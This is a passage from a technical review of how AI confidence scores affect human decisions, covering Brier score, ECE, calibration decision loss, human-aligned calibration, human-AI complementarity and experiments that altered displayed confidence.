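The logarithmic score is also an average over thresholds, with weights proportional to $1/(t(1-t))$. A threshold of 1% gets about 25 times the weight of one at 50%. In the earlier eviction example, the Brier score barely penalized a model for putting a 1% risk at 0.01%, because only people with thresholds between those two numbers would act differently, and those thresholds cover less than 1% of the range. The logarithmic score gives those thresholds much more weight.

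Levinstein points out that neither weighting fits every case. Whether the chance of a house fire is 1% or 0.01% should affect how much someone pays for insurance, but almost nobody would act differently if a chance were one in a million rather than one in ten million.

### ECE as a limit on the loss

ECE limits how much a user can lose by trusting stated confidence. Suppose a group of answers has confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$. If the user's threshold $t$ is not between them, the user makes the same choice as someone who knew the accuracy, and loses nothing. If $t$ is between them, the user makes the wrong choice and loses $|a_k - t|$ per question on average, which is at most $|a_k - c_k|$. Averaged over all groups, the loss is therefore at most the ECE.

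C has an ECE of 0.2, so miscalibration can lower a user's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The user at 60% loses five points, and the user at 85% loses none. A user just below 80% loses the most, nearly 15.

The limit also applies when comparing a user's accuracy with and without the assistant. If the confidence is perfectly calibrated, the user accepts only answers that are more reliable than their own, so the assistant can't lower their accuracy. With an ECE of 0.05, the assistant can lower their accuracy by at most five percentage points. This guarantee is useful to a developer who knows nothing about the users, and the Brier score doesn't provide it.

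*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong with the Brier score alone. An event happens half the time. One forecaster always says 50% and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another always says 0% or 100%, is right 80% of the time, and has a better score of 0.20.

Someone using these forecasts has to bet on each event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Betting that it will happen is the better choice whenever its chance is above 10%. Someone who follows the constant forecast always bets that the event will happen, and earns 0.4 per bet on average. Someone who follows the forecaster with the better Brier score earns only 0.3, because that forecaster's 0% forecasts are wrong a fifth of the time and each of those errors loses 0.9.

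Kleinberg and colleagues prove that someone who trusts calibrated forecasts does at least as well, on average, as someone who knows only the overall frequency. If the forecasts are miscalibrated, the person who trusts them can do worse, but by no more than four times the ECE per decision. Both results hold for any number of options and any payoffs between −1 and 1.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, ask how much users would gain if someone replaced each stated probability with the frequency actually observed at that probability. They define the calibration decision loss (CDL) as the largest possible gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

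$$\text{ECE}^2 \le \text{CDL} \le 2\,\text{ECE}$$

For C's ECE of 0.2, the worst-case loss is between 0.04 and 0.4. The upper limit is twice as high as in the accept-or-decide model because a wrong choice can cause a larger loss when the alternative is certain to fail.

The user's measured loss can differ greatly between the alternatives used in these two results. In the altered version of A, right answers had very slightly higher confidence than wrong ones, which raised the ECE to 0.42. The user who gets 60% right alone still accepts every answer and gets 70% right, so they lose nothing compared with knowing only the overall frequency. But if each confidence score were replaced with its observed frequency, the user would know exactly which answers were right, and their accuracy would rise to 88%. By Hu and Wu's standard, the user therefore loses 18 percentage points. Most of that loss comes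 from information in tiny differences between the scores, which few users would notice.

### Why the limit is often far from the real loss

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes ECE as only a loose upper bound on decision loss. In an example from Hu and Wu, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second, so the ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would make the same choices with the corrected forecasts of 20% and 80%, so they lose nothing from the miscalibration.

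The difference tends to be larger when confidence takes many values, because ECE counts errors at every level, while a decision with two options depends only on errors near one threshold. Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions spread evenly over 100 confidence levels, and each level is off by 0.1. The ECE is 0.1, so the general limit on the loss is 0.2. But for a user with a threshold of 50%, only the levels between about 40% and 60% can lead to a wrong choice. Counting just those levels reduces the limit to about 0.04.

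The guarantee also requires the ECE to be accurate. The earlier model was right on 89% of the answers it gave a confidence of 0.81 and 81% of those it gave 0.89, but its ECE was 0 because both levels were in one bin. A user who is right 85% of the time alone would reject the better answers and accept the worse ones, and so be right only 83% of the time. An ECE of 0 should rule out doing worse with the model than without it.

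Even an accurate ECE only puts an upper bound on the harm from trusting an assistant's confidence, and doesn't measure how much the assistant helps. For example, assistant A has an ECE of 0 but doesn't help anyone who is right more than 70% of the time.

### When the user knows the scale

The Brier and ECE results apply to users who take the model's confidence at face value. Li and Steyvers derive the accuracy of a user at the opposite extreme, who knows exactly how often the model is right at each confidence level.

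Their model converts confidence to log-odds, $\ln(c/(1-c))$, which can take any value rather than only those between 0 and 1. On that scale, confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, but the average is lower for wrong answers. The separation $d$ is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. It measures discrimination, and in this model it determines the AUROC, which is 0.5 when $d$ is 0 and about 0.92 when $d$ is 2.

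The user finds the level of confidence at which the model is exactly as accurate as they are, accepts answers above it and decides alone on the rest. If the model's accuracy is $a$ and the user's own is $t$, their combined accuracy is

$$t\,\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

$$\text{where}\quad r = \frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{t}{1-t} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}\right) - \frac{d}{2}$$

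Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the model's right answers that the user rejects, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that the user rejects. The first part of the sum covers the questions the user answers alone, and the second covers the right answers the user accepts.

The formula does not measure calibration. If someone rescales the confidence so that every score is too high, the user's switching point moves by the same amount, so the user accepts the same answers as before. C becomes as useful as B for the same reason. The formula depends only on the model's accuracy, its discrimination and the user's own confidence, which is assumed to be calibrated and equal to $t$ on every question.

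If a user who is 60% accurate alone works with a model that has 70% accuracy and a separation of 2, $r$ is −1.22. The user rejects 11% of the model's right answers and 78% of its wrong ones, and ends up with 81% accuracy. With a model that has 75% accuracy but a separation of only 0.5, the same user rejects 13% of the wrong answers and ends up with about 75% accuracy, about six points lower than with the less accurate model.

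Whether this happens depends on the user:

| User's accuracy alone | With model at 70%, separation 2 | With model at 75%, separation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 73% | 75% |
| 60% | 81% | 75% |
| 90% | 93% | 90% |

A user who is right 30% of the time without the model can add too little when the model is unsure, so the model's accuracy matters most. Li and Steyvers found no reversals for a user who is almost always wrong alone, because that user should accept every answer the model gives.

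They also extend the formula to users whose confidence varies from question to question. Reversals still occur, and the result depends on both the user's average confidence and how much it varies.

Li and Steyvers acknowledge that the formula gives an upper limit on what people can achieve, because real users rarely know a model's scale exactly. Still, people in their experiment did better with more discriminating assistants.

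The bell curves may also not fit language models, because stated confidence often falls on a few round numbers and 100% confidence has infinite log-odds. Two assistants can have the same accuracy and AUROC but be worth different amounts to the same user, as with B and D. The formula can't reflect this difference because it assumes one particular shape for the confidence scores, so its figures for a real model are approximate.

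### Counting effort and mistakes

Accuracy leaves out the afternoon that the tenant might spend checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, add this cost to the accept-or-decide model. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\beta$ points, while deciding alone costs $\lambda$ points of effort. A user who is right with probability $t$ alone should accept an answer when its confidence is at least

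$$t - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

In the main simulations, a user who works alone is always right but loses half a point for the effort, while accepting a wrong answer loses one point. The user should therefore accept an answer that is more than 75% likely to be right, because doing so saves effort. If a mistake loses five points, the threshold rises to 92%.

With the main settings, the user would check every answer from A and earn 0.5 points per question, the same as with no assistant. With B, they would earn 0.65. If they trusted C's scores, they would earn 0.4, because they would accept the answers it scores at 0.8, half of which are wrong. C was never worse than A for the user at 60%, but this user would do better with no assistant than with C until they learn how its scores correspond to accuracy.

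Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers in the usual way, then retrained them to maximize the team's expected utility, meaning its average points under this rule for accepting answers. No people took part. On an artificial dataset that a simple classifier couldn't fit perfectly, retraining cut accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised expected team utility from 0.52 to more than 0.6. The retrained classifier made more mistakes on questions where it was unsure, which the user would check anyway, but it also gave more answers that were confident enough for the user to accept.

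They also used four real datasets, on loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. With the same simple type of classifier, retraining lowered accuracy on all four and raised expected utility on three. But realized utility, calculated from the decisions the simulated team made, fell on all four.

Bansal and colleagues attribute this to a known mismatch between the measures used in training and evaluation. Their formula for expected utility suggests a more specific cause. When a user accepts an answer, the formula treats the classifier's confidence in the true outcome as the chance that the decision is right, even though the accepted answer already determines whether it is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point, and a classifier gives 80% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time. Accepting those answers earns an average of 0.6 points each,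 but the formula gives 0.36. If the classifier raised its confidence to 100% without changing any answers, the formula would give 0.6. The formula therefore rewards overconfidence, as the unsquared version of the Brier score does.

This changes how to read the results for credit risk and reoffending. The original classifiers were helping, with realized utilities of 0.575 and 0.520, compared with the 0.5 the user would earn alone. The formula instead put the team slightly below 0.5. After retraining, the formula and the realized utility both equal 0.5, apparently because the classifiers had become so unsure that the user checked everything.

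Realized utility also rose on the artificial dataset, from 0.593 to 0.654, which still supports the main claim. The evidence from real data is much weaker. Bansal and colleagues reduced each real dataset to two variables and searched exhaustively for the classifier with the highest realized utility. That classifier beat the usual one by less than 0.01 on two datasets and did slightly worse on the other two.

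### Comparing scores with betting returns

Prediction markets make it possible to compare the scores with money won or lost, at least for a mechanical user. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, scored models on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three-quarters of them in sports. For each possible outcome, they simulated a one-dollar bet on "yes" if the model's probability was above the market price, and on "no" otherwise. The market price is therefore the threshold, and it is different for every bet. They highlighted five models:

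| | Brier score (rank) | ECE (rank) | Return per dollar (rank) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (2) | $0.943 (1) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 (2) | 0.043 (3) | $0.864 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (3) | 0.041 (1) | $0.909 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (4) | 0.067 (5) | $0.883 (3) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 (5) | 0.060 (4) | $0.805 (5) |

All five models returned less than $1, so they all lost money. Ranking by Brier score correctly put the model with the highest return first and the one with the lowest return last, while ranking by ECE put Claude first and Gemini last. The returns are too uncertain to rank the middle three models. Claude's 95% interval runs from about $0.81 to $1.01, which includes the estimates for both Grok and Gemini. The data do show that GPT-5 returned more than Llama.

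Brier scores and returns can differ because a forecast can score well by matching the market, which leaves no useful disagreement to bet on. The models saw the market prices before making their forecasts. A model that repeated those prices would have had a Brier score of 0.187, better than every model here except GPT-5, and an ECE of 0.069, worse than all five. Yang and colleagues calculate that bets based on the market's own probabilities returned about $0.90 per dollar, less than bets based on Claude's forecasts, which had a worse Brier score.

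## Allowing for what the person knows and the model does not

The accept-or-decide model left out anything the user knows about a particular case beyond what the assistant reports. Users often do know more, and then even perfectly calibrated confidence can mislead them. For example, a tenant may remember what the landlord promised, and a doctor who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in the patient's record.

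Suppose a model reads chest X-rays and gives each patient either a 10% or a 60% chance of a lung infection. Before seeing that number, a doctor examines the patient and is either suspicious or not. These are the results for 200 imaginary patients:

| | Model gives 10% | Model gives 60% | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor not suspicious | 4 of 80 infected (5%) | 36 of 40 infected (90%) | 40 of 120 (33%) |
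| Doctor suspicious | 6 of 20 infected (30%) | 24 of 60 infected (40%) | 30 of 80 (38%) |
| All patients | 10 of 100 (10%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |

The model has an ECE of 0, and the doctor's suspicion is a weak but genuine sign of infection. Yet among patients to whom the model gives a 60% chance of infection, 90% are infected when the doctor isn't suspicious and 40% when the doctor is. This could happen if many of the patients are heavy smokers, with coughs that make the doctor suspicious and scars that look like infection on an X-ray. In a patient without a cough, the same kind of shadow on the X-ray nearly always means infection.

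The doctor is right most often when treating only patients whose chance of infection is above 50%. These are the patients to whom the model gives a 60% chance and whom the doctor does not suspect of being infected. Treating only them is right for 162 of the 200 patients (81%), compared with 75% for following the model alone. A cautious doctor who treats only when both signs point to infection is right for 59%, which is worse than treating nobody (65%).

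### The 2023 theorem

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) describes this situation with a causal model. The person and the AI model both have some facts about a case, and only the person has others. The person forms their own confidence $h$ that the outcome will be "yes", then sees the AI model's confidence $b$ and makes a yes-or-no decision. The payoff is higher when the decision matches the outcome. The causal model also allows people to differ from one another, and the same person to decide differently in cases with the same $h$ and $b$.

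A decision-maker counts as rational here if higher confidence never changes their decision from yes to no. For example, a doctor who treats a patient when the doctor's own confidence and the model's are both 70% would also treat if both were 80% and everything else stayed the same.

The theorem is that, for a broad class of payoffs, there are data distributions where every rational rule for deciding is worse than the best possible rule, even though the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the frequency of the outcome. The X-ray table is an example. Following the model is the best rational rule there, but it falls six percentage points short of the best possible rule.

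This is a claim about what can happen. It doesn't imply that calibrated models are always worse or that uncalibrated confidence would be better, although the heading above it in the paper, "Impossibility of AI-Assisted Decision Making Under Calibration", could give that impression. The doctor in the example gets 75% right with the model and 65% without it. The problem also depends on the stakes. If missing an infection were so harmful that the doctor should treat anyone with a chance of infection above 20%, the best rule would be to treat everyone except patients for whom neither the doctor's assessment nor the model's raises concern. That rule is rational in the required sense, so the problem would disappear.

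A better model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can arise even when the model's confidence equals the true probability given the model's inputs.

"Rational" is a slightly odd word for the requirement, since a doctor who knew the table would be foolish not to use it. But the requirement seems to describe how people behave. In the data that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyzed, people's confidence rose and fell with the model's, whatever they had thought before seeing it.

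### Human alignment

Their proposed remedy is human alignment. The model's confidence is perfectly aligned with a person's if raising either confidence, or both, never lowers the frequency of the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

Here $Y=1$ means the outcome is "yes". In particular, at each level of the person's own confidence, "yes" must be at least as likely when the model's number is higher. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that under perfect alignment, some rational rule is the best possible rule. If alignment is slightly off, the loss is small.

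One way to get alignment is to calibrate the model separately at each level of the person's confidence $h$, which is a form of multicalibration. The model's confidence $b$ then satisfies $P(Y=1 \mid h, b) = b$, so a higher $b$ always means a higher frequency of $Y=1$, whatever the person's confidence.

In the example, the system would first ask whether the doctor is suspicious. If the doctor isn't, it would change its 10% to 5% and its 60% to 90%. If the doctor is, it would change its 10% to 30% and its 60% to 40%. A doctor who treats whenever the system's probability is above 50% would now be right 81% of the time. The ECE is 0 before and after the change, while the Brier score improves from 0.165 to 0.130.

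Developers can allow for what the person knows by applying histogram binning separately at each level of the person's confidence. How much data they need depends on the rarest level. If a doctor is "certain" about one patient in 50, collecting even 50 such cases takes about 2,500 patients.

To measure misalignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez group the cases by both confidences and look for places where the frequency falls when it should rise or stay the same. The maximum alignment error is the largest such fall, which is 0.5 in the X-ray table. They computed it for four tasks in which people gave their confidence before and after seeing a model's. The data covered 471 people and 15,063 predictions. AUROC here compares "yes" outcomes with "no" outcomes:

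| Task | ECE | Maximum alignment error | AUROC, model alone | AUROC, people alone | AUROC, people with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming a city from a photo | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Dating a painting | 0.084 | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 0.085 | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Guessing income from census data | 0.109 | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

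The painting and sarcasm tasks have nearly the same ECE but very different alignment errors, so ECE can fail to detect this problem in practice. The evidence that alignment improves decisions is weaker. People with the model did better than the model alone only in the best-aligned task, and only by 0.003. They nearly matched it in the worst-aligned task and fell furthest behind in the painting task, which had the second-best alignment.

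Each task also had only about 32 different items, or about four for each of the eight levels of model confidence, so one unusual painting could create or hide a violation. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez advise caution because they compared different tasks instead of varying alignment within one. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an experiment that varied alignment within a single task, a card game with 703 players.

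Alignment should also make it easier to learn to use a model. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that under perfect alignment, the best rule sets one threshold on the model's confidence for each level of the person's confidence. With four levels for the person and ten for the model, the person has to learn four thresholds instead of 40 decisions. In tests on data from the card game and the four tasks, learning algorithms that assumed this structure made fewer serious mistakes than those that didn't, except in the census task. No people did the learning, so these tests don't show how quickly a doctor would learn the thresholds.

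### When a team can beat both its members

Alignment makes good decisions easier to find, but it doesn't guarantee complementarity. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give a condition for that. They divide cases into types and assume that, for each type, the team's average loss lies somewhere between the person's and the model's. The weight $w$ says how close it is to the person's. If the model has the lower loss overall, the team beats both members exactly when

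$$(L_P - L_M)\,\mathbb{E}[w] < \text{Cov}(w,\ \ell_M - \ell_P)$$

where $\ell_P$ and $\ell_M$ are the person's and the model's losses on each type of case, and $L_P$ and $L_M$ are their averages. The left side is the cost of giving weight to the weaker member. The right side is large when the person gets more weight on the cases where the model does worse by comparison.

In their example, doctors and a model grade the severity of a disease, and the loss is the average number of grades by which they miss. There are two equally common types of patient:

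| | Doctor alone | Model alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| First version, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| First version, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Second version, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Second version, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Second version, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

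The left side of the condition is 0.125 in both versions. The right side is 0.10 in the first version, so the team does worse than the model alone, and 0.175 in the second, so the team does better than either the doctor or the model alone. The doctor's average loss, the model's average loss and the weights are the same in both versions. The versions differ only in how the errors are spread over the patients, which cannot be determined from any average of the model's own errors.

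Complementarity is impossible if the person gets the same weight on every case, because the right side is then zero. It is also impossible if either the person or the model is at least as good as the other on every type. Even a team that achieves complementarity can't improve on the person for every type. In the second version, the loss for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the team.

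The assumption about losses leaves out teams that pool their evidence and do better on a type of case than either member could alone, so the condition may be too pessimistic for some of these teams.

### Combining and delegating automatically

Merging the person's and the model's opinions with a fixed formula would avoid relying on the person's judgement about the model, but the result can be less accurate than either opinion alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, for yes-or-no questions, any formula that never does worse than the less accurate of the two must always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain. This holds even if both give calibrated probabilities, for the same reason as in the X-ray table, where 60% stops being calibrated once the doctor's opinion is known. A formula can do better if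 its designer has data on how the two opinions and the outcome are related.

Nalisnick and colleagues study calibration in such systems. They assume that the person and the model are each calibrated for their own way of grouping the cases, and that the person gives only an answer, drawn at random according to the person's probabilities. They prove that the best combination of that answer with the model's probabilities stays calibrated for the model's groups but generally not for the person's. A doctor who answers "infected" could believe the probability of infection is 40% or 90%, and the system receives the same answer in either case.

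They also analyze a popular method from Kerrigan and colleagues, which multiplies the model's probability for each outcome by how often the person gives their answer when that outcome is true. Suppose the model gives an 80% chance of infection, or odds of 4 to 1, and the doctor says "infected", which they say for 80% of infected patients and 20% of healthy ones. The method multiplies the odds by four (80/20), to 16 to 1, or 94%. That is correct if, given the true outcome, the doctor's answer is independent of the model's output. But if both answers are based on the same X-ray and the model has already used all the information in it, the chance is still 80%, and the method has counted the same evidence twice.

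Nalisnick and colleagues tested this method on 28,997 classifications of noisy photographs by 145 people. They changed an image classifier's temperature to make it better or worse calibrated, then combined each version with one human answer per image. The best-calibrated version never gave the best combined predictions, and a second set of human image labels gave similar results. They also tested skin-lesion images, using other classifiers in place of people. There, the best-calibrated version did give the best combined predictions when the simulated person saw only the patient's age, sex and lesion site, and the model saw only the image. So a lower ECE can fail to improve a team's predictions even when a formula combines them and no one misreads the model's confidence.

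The other option is delegation, in which a program sends each case to either the person or the model. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the program makes the best choices only if it can distinguish the cases where the person is better. It generally can't do this when the difference depends on something only the person can see. In the X-ray example, a program given only the model's 60% should always choose the model, because the doctor alone would treat nobody. The team then stays at 75%. Nalisnick and colleagues' results on delegation are purely theoretical.

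### What an evaluator has to collect

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC use only the model's confidence and the correct answers. If the doctor in the example were suspicious of patients at random, all three scores would stay the same, but the team's best possible accuracy would fall from 81% to 75%. Refining the scores cannot reveal this difference, so an evaluator also needs people's answers on the same items, preferably recorded with their confidence and before they see the model's output.

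With those data, the Brier score becomes more useful. A forecast that always gives the overall infection rate of 35% scores 0.2275, and the best forecast from the doctor's suspicion alone is hardly better, at 0.2271. The model scores 0.165, and the best forecast from both scores 0.130. The model therefore lowers the score by 0.0625 on its own, but by 0.097 when added to the doctor's suspicion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this second reduction the marginal value of the AI. It can also be much smaller than the first, because a model may improve its own score by getting better at what the expert already knows. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) uses the Brier score in this way to compare image classifiers. Each classifier supplied at least 20% of the total available information value beyond what the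 human decisions had already used.

Collecting the answers is expensive. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 people to answer 1,886 questions, with three to five answers per question, or about 5,700 to 9,400 answers in total. Results from these participants may not apply to experts. People's confidence ratings are also noisy, which can distort both measurements of alignment and attempts to improve it.

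In that effort, GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and choosing between its answers and people's by confidence raised this to only 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy to about 78% at most. The model's confidence differed too little between its right and wrong answers to identify those questions.

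### When the problem disappears

Calibrated confidence is automatically aligned if the person's opinion adds no information about the outcome beyond the model's confidence. When the model gives 60% confidence, the outcome then occurs 60% of the time, whatever the person thinks. Seeing the same data as the model doesn't guarantee this, because a person may notice something in the data that the model missed.

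*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test whether doctors use information that isn't in patients' records. The test pairs patients whose records are nearly identical, randomly swaps the doctors' decisions within pairs, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped ones, the doctors must be using such information. Emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with internal bleeding passed this test, although a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than they were. To check whether doctors use information that a particular model's confidence doesn't reflect, an evaluator can pair patients by that confidence instead of by their records.

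Ignoring extra knowledge also does no harm if it would never change the decision. In the X-ray example, a doctor who should treat anyone with a chance above 35% would treat every patient at 60% and nobody at 10%, suspicious or not. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, looked for this in real X-ray readings by five radiologists for five conditions, or 25 reader-condition pairs. The readings added much predictive information to a classifier's probabilities. They would have changed some decisions in all 25 pairs at a treatment threshold of 50%, but in only seven pairs at a threshold of 83%.

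## Experiments that changed the confidence people were shown

The calculations so far have been about users who follow a fixed rule. To learn what people really do with a confidence score, researchers change the score and compare the decisions. In the studies below, the advice came from an image classifier or a simulated system, so the researchers could usually keep the answers the same and alter only the confidence. The studies differ in what they altered and what they measured:

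| Task | People | Did calibration change? | Did discrimination change? | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City photos | 252 | Yes | Not controlled | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
| Paintings, cities, sarcasm, incomes | 50 per task | Yes | No | Accuracy after the advice |
| Skin lesions | 50 | Slightly | Hardly | Switching to the AI's answer |
| Dots, with distorted scales | 200 | Yes | Only on a reversed scale | Accuracy at judging the AI |
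| Dots, with five different AIs | 110 | Probably | Yes | Accuracy after the advice |
| Logic puzzles | 184 | Not separately | Yes | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
| Card game | 703 | No | Not in the main comparison | Making the best guess |
| Blood cells | 300 | Yes | No | Later judgements without the AI |

### Shifting every score up or down

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. The AI was right on 70% of the photos in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Individual confidence scores stayed within 15 points of the average. Nobody found out which answers were right.

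| Average confidence | How often people adopted the advice | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

The accept-or-decide model helps to explain why a ten-point shift mattered so much. People got about 65% of these photos right without help, so a typical person who took the scores at face value would have used about 65% as the threshold for accepting an answer. In the overconfident group, every score was at least 65%, so that person would have accepted every answer. In the underconfident group, the scores ran from 45% to 75%, and the same person would have rejected most answers.

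The researchers called the middle group's AI well calibrated because its average confidence equaled its accuracy. This is a weaker requirement than calibration at each level of confidence. The experiment also didn't control how well the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones, so differences in discrimination could have contributed to the result.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing people overconfident advice helped them. They asked two-choice questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photo, sarcasm in online comments and people's incomes. The "AI" advice was the average answer of an earlier group of people, and it had an ECE of 0.074. Participants knew the advice was right about 80% of the time but got no feedback on individual questions.

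The researchers first collected answers from 246 people who saw the original confidence. They trained small neural networks on these answers to predict whether a person would respond to the advice, and by how much. They then looked for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve the predicted final answers. For a recommended answer with confidence $c$, the new confidence $c'$ is given by

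$$\ln\frac{c'}{1-c'} = \alpha \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the displayed confidence rise faster, and $\beta$ sets its minimum. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, the displayed confidence is never below about 73%. This adjustment changes only calibration, not accuracy or AUROC, as with temperature scaling on two-choice questions.

The simulation predicted a gain of 1.9 percentage points in final accuracy. Vodrahalli and colleagues then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly assigned them to see the original or the exaggerated confidence. Exaggeration improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks. In a repeat with 50 British participants per task, it raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. With the American and British results combined, the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

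Both studies used city photos, and their results probably differ mostly because of how accurate the advice was. In the 2022 study, the advice on cities was right 87% of the time, but people who saw the original confidence were right only about 77% of the time. They would have done better by always following the advice, so a display that made them follow it more often was likely to help.

In the 2024 study, the AI's advice was right 70% of the time. If people's accuracy started near 65%, those who saw the calibrated scores also ended up at about 77%, which was better than the AI. Following the AI more often would have lowered their accuracy toward 70%.

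If this explanation is right, exaggerating confidence helps people who underuse good advice, but should harm those who already rely on advice too much. The gains in the 2022 study were largest on paintings and cities, where the advice was most accurate and high confidence was therefore less of an exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method isn't suitable for practical use and can mislead users. They didn't test whether people would adapt to the exaggerated scores over time.

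### Raw and recalibrated percentages

*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) compared a classifier's raw confidence with a recalibrated version and found no clear benefit from recalibration alone. Fifty people without training in diagnosing skin cancer judged 15 images of skin lesions, before and after seeing the classifier's answer. One group saw the answer without a confidence figure, and the others saw it with a raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage, or the recalibrated confidence as a count out of 100 similar images.

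The classifier was right on 12 of the 15 images. People were right 53% of the time before seeing its advice and 67% after. Their main mistake was excessive caution. Before the advice, they answered "cancer" 59% of the time, although only three of the 15 lesions were cancerous.

People who saw the confidence as counts switched to the classifier's answer more often when its confidence was higher, as expected if they were using it. Those who saw percentages, raw or recalibrated, showed no sign of this. When their first answer was right and the classifier's was wrong, people who saw counts still switched in 12 of 21 cases, compared with 8 of 18 for people who saw no confidence. This difference could easily be due to chance.

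This was a weak test of calibration. Each group had only about a dozen people, and the raw and recalibrated percentages differed by about eight points on average. Recalibration lowered the ECE from 0.11 to 0.06, but the test set had only 50 images, and with so few, even a perfectly calibrated model can have ECEs of that size by chance. The researchers also chose the recalibration method based on its results on those same images.

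The display also applied the confidence twice when calculating the counts. For an image with 72% confidence, it showed the classifier labeling 72 of 100 similar images benign, with 51 of those 72 really being benign. But a calibrated classifier that gave 100 images a 72% chance of being benign would label all 100 benign and be correct for 72 of them.

This makes differences in confidence look larger. A confidence of 95% becomes a final count of about 90, while 60% becomes 36. The wider spread may partly explain why people responded to the counts. Also, no group saw uncalibrated counts, so the experiment can't show whether calibration contributed to the effect.

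### Learning what the scores mean

People who never learn the right answers can't easily discover that a confidence score of 80% is too high. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can correct for distorted confidence scores when they get feedback.

The 200 participants watched colored dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which color was most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colors were equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who applied the best rule to it would have judged correctly on 97% of the 50 trials.

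| Scale | When to judge the AI right | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above about 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above about 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence misled people at first. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% on the standard scale. By the last ten trials, those rates had fallen to 19% and 18%.

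The standard scale wasn't well calibrated either, since an answer with 70% confidence on it was almost certain to be right. The way the researchers generated the scores implies an ECE of roughly 0.25 on the standard scale, 0.3 on the two shifted scales and 0.7 on the reversed one. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn several miscalibrated scales about equally well, but it included no calibrated scale for comparison.

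Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in which a person turns the AI's confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

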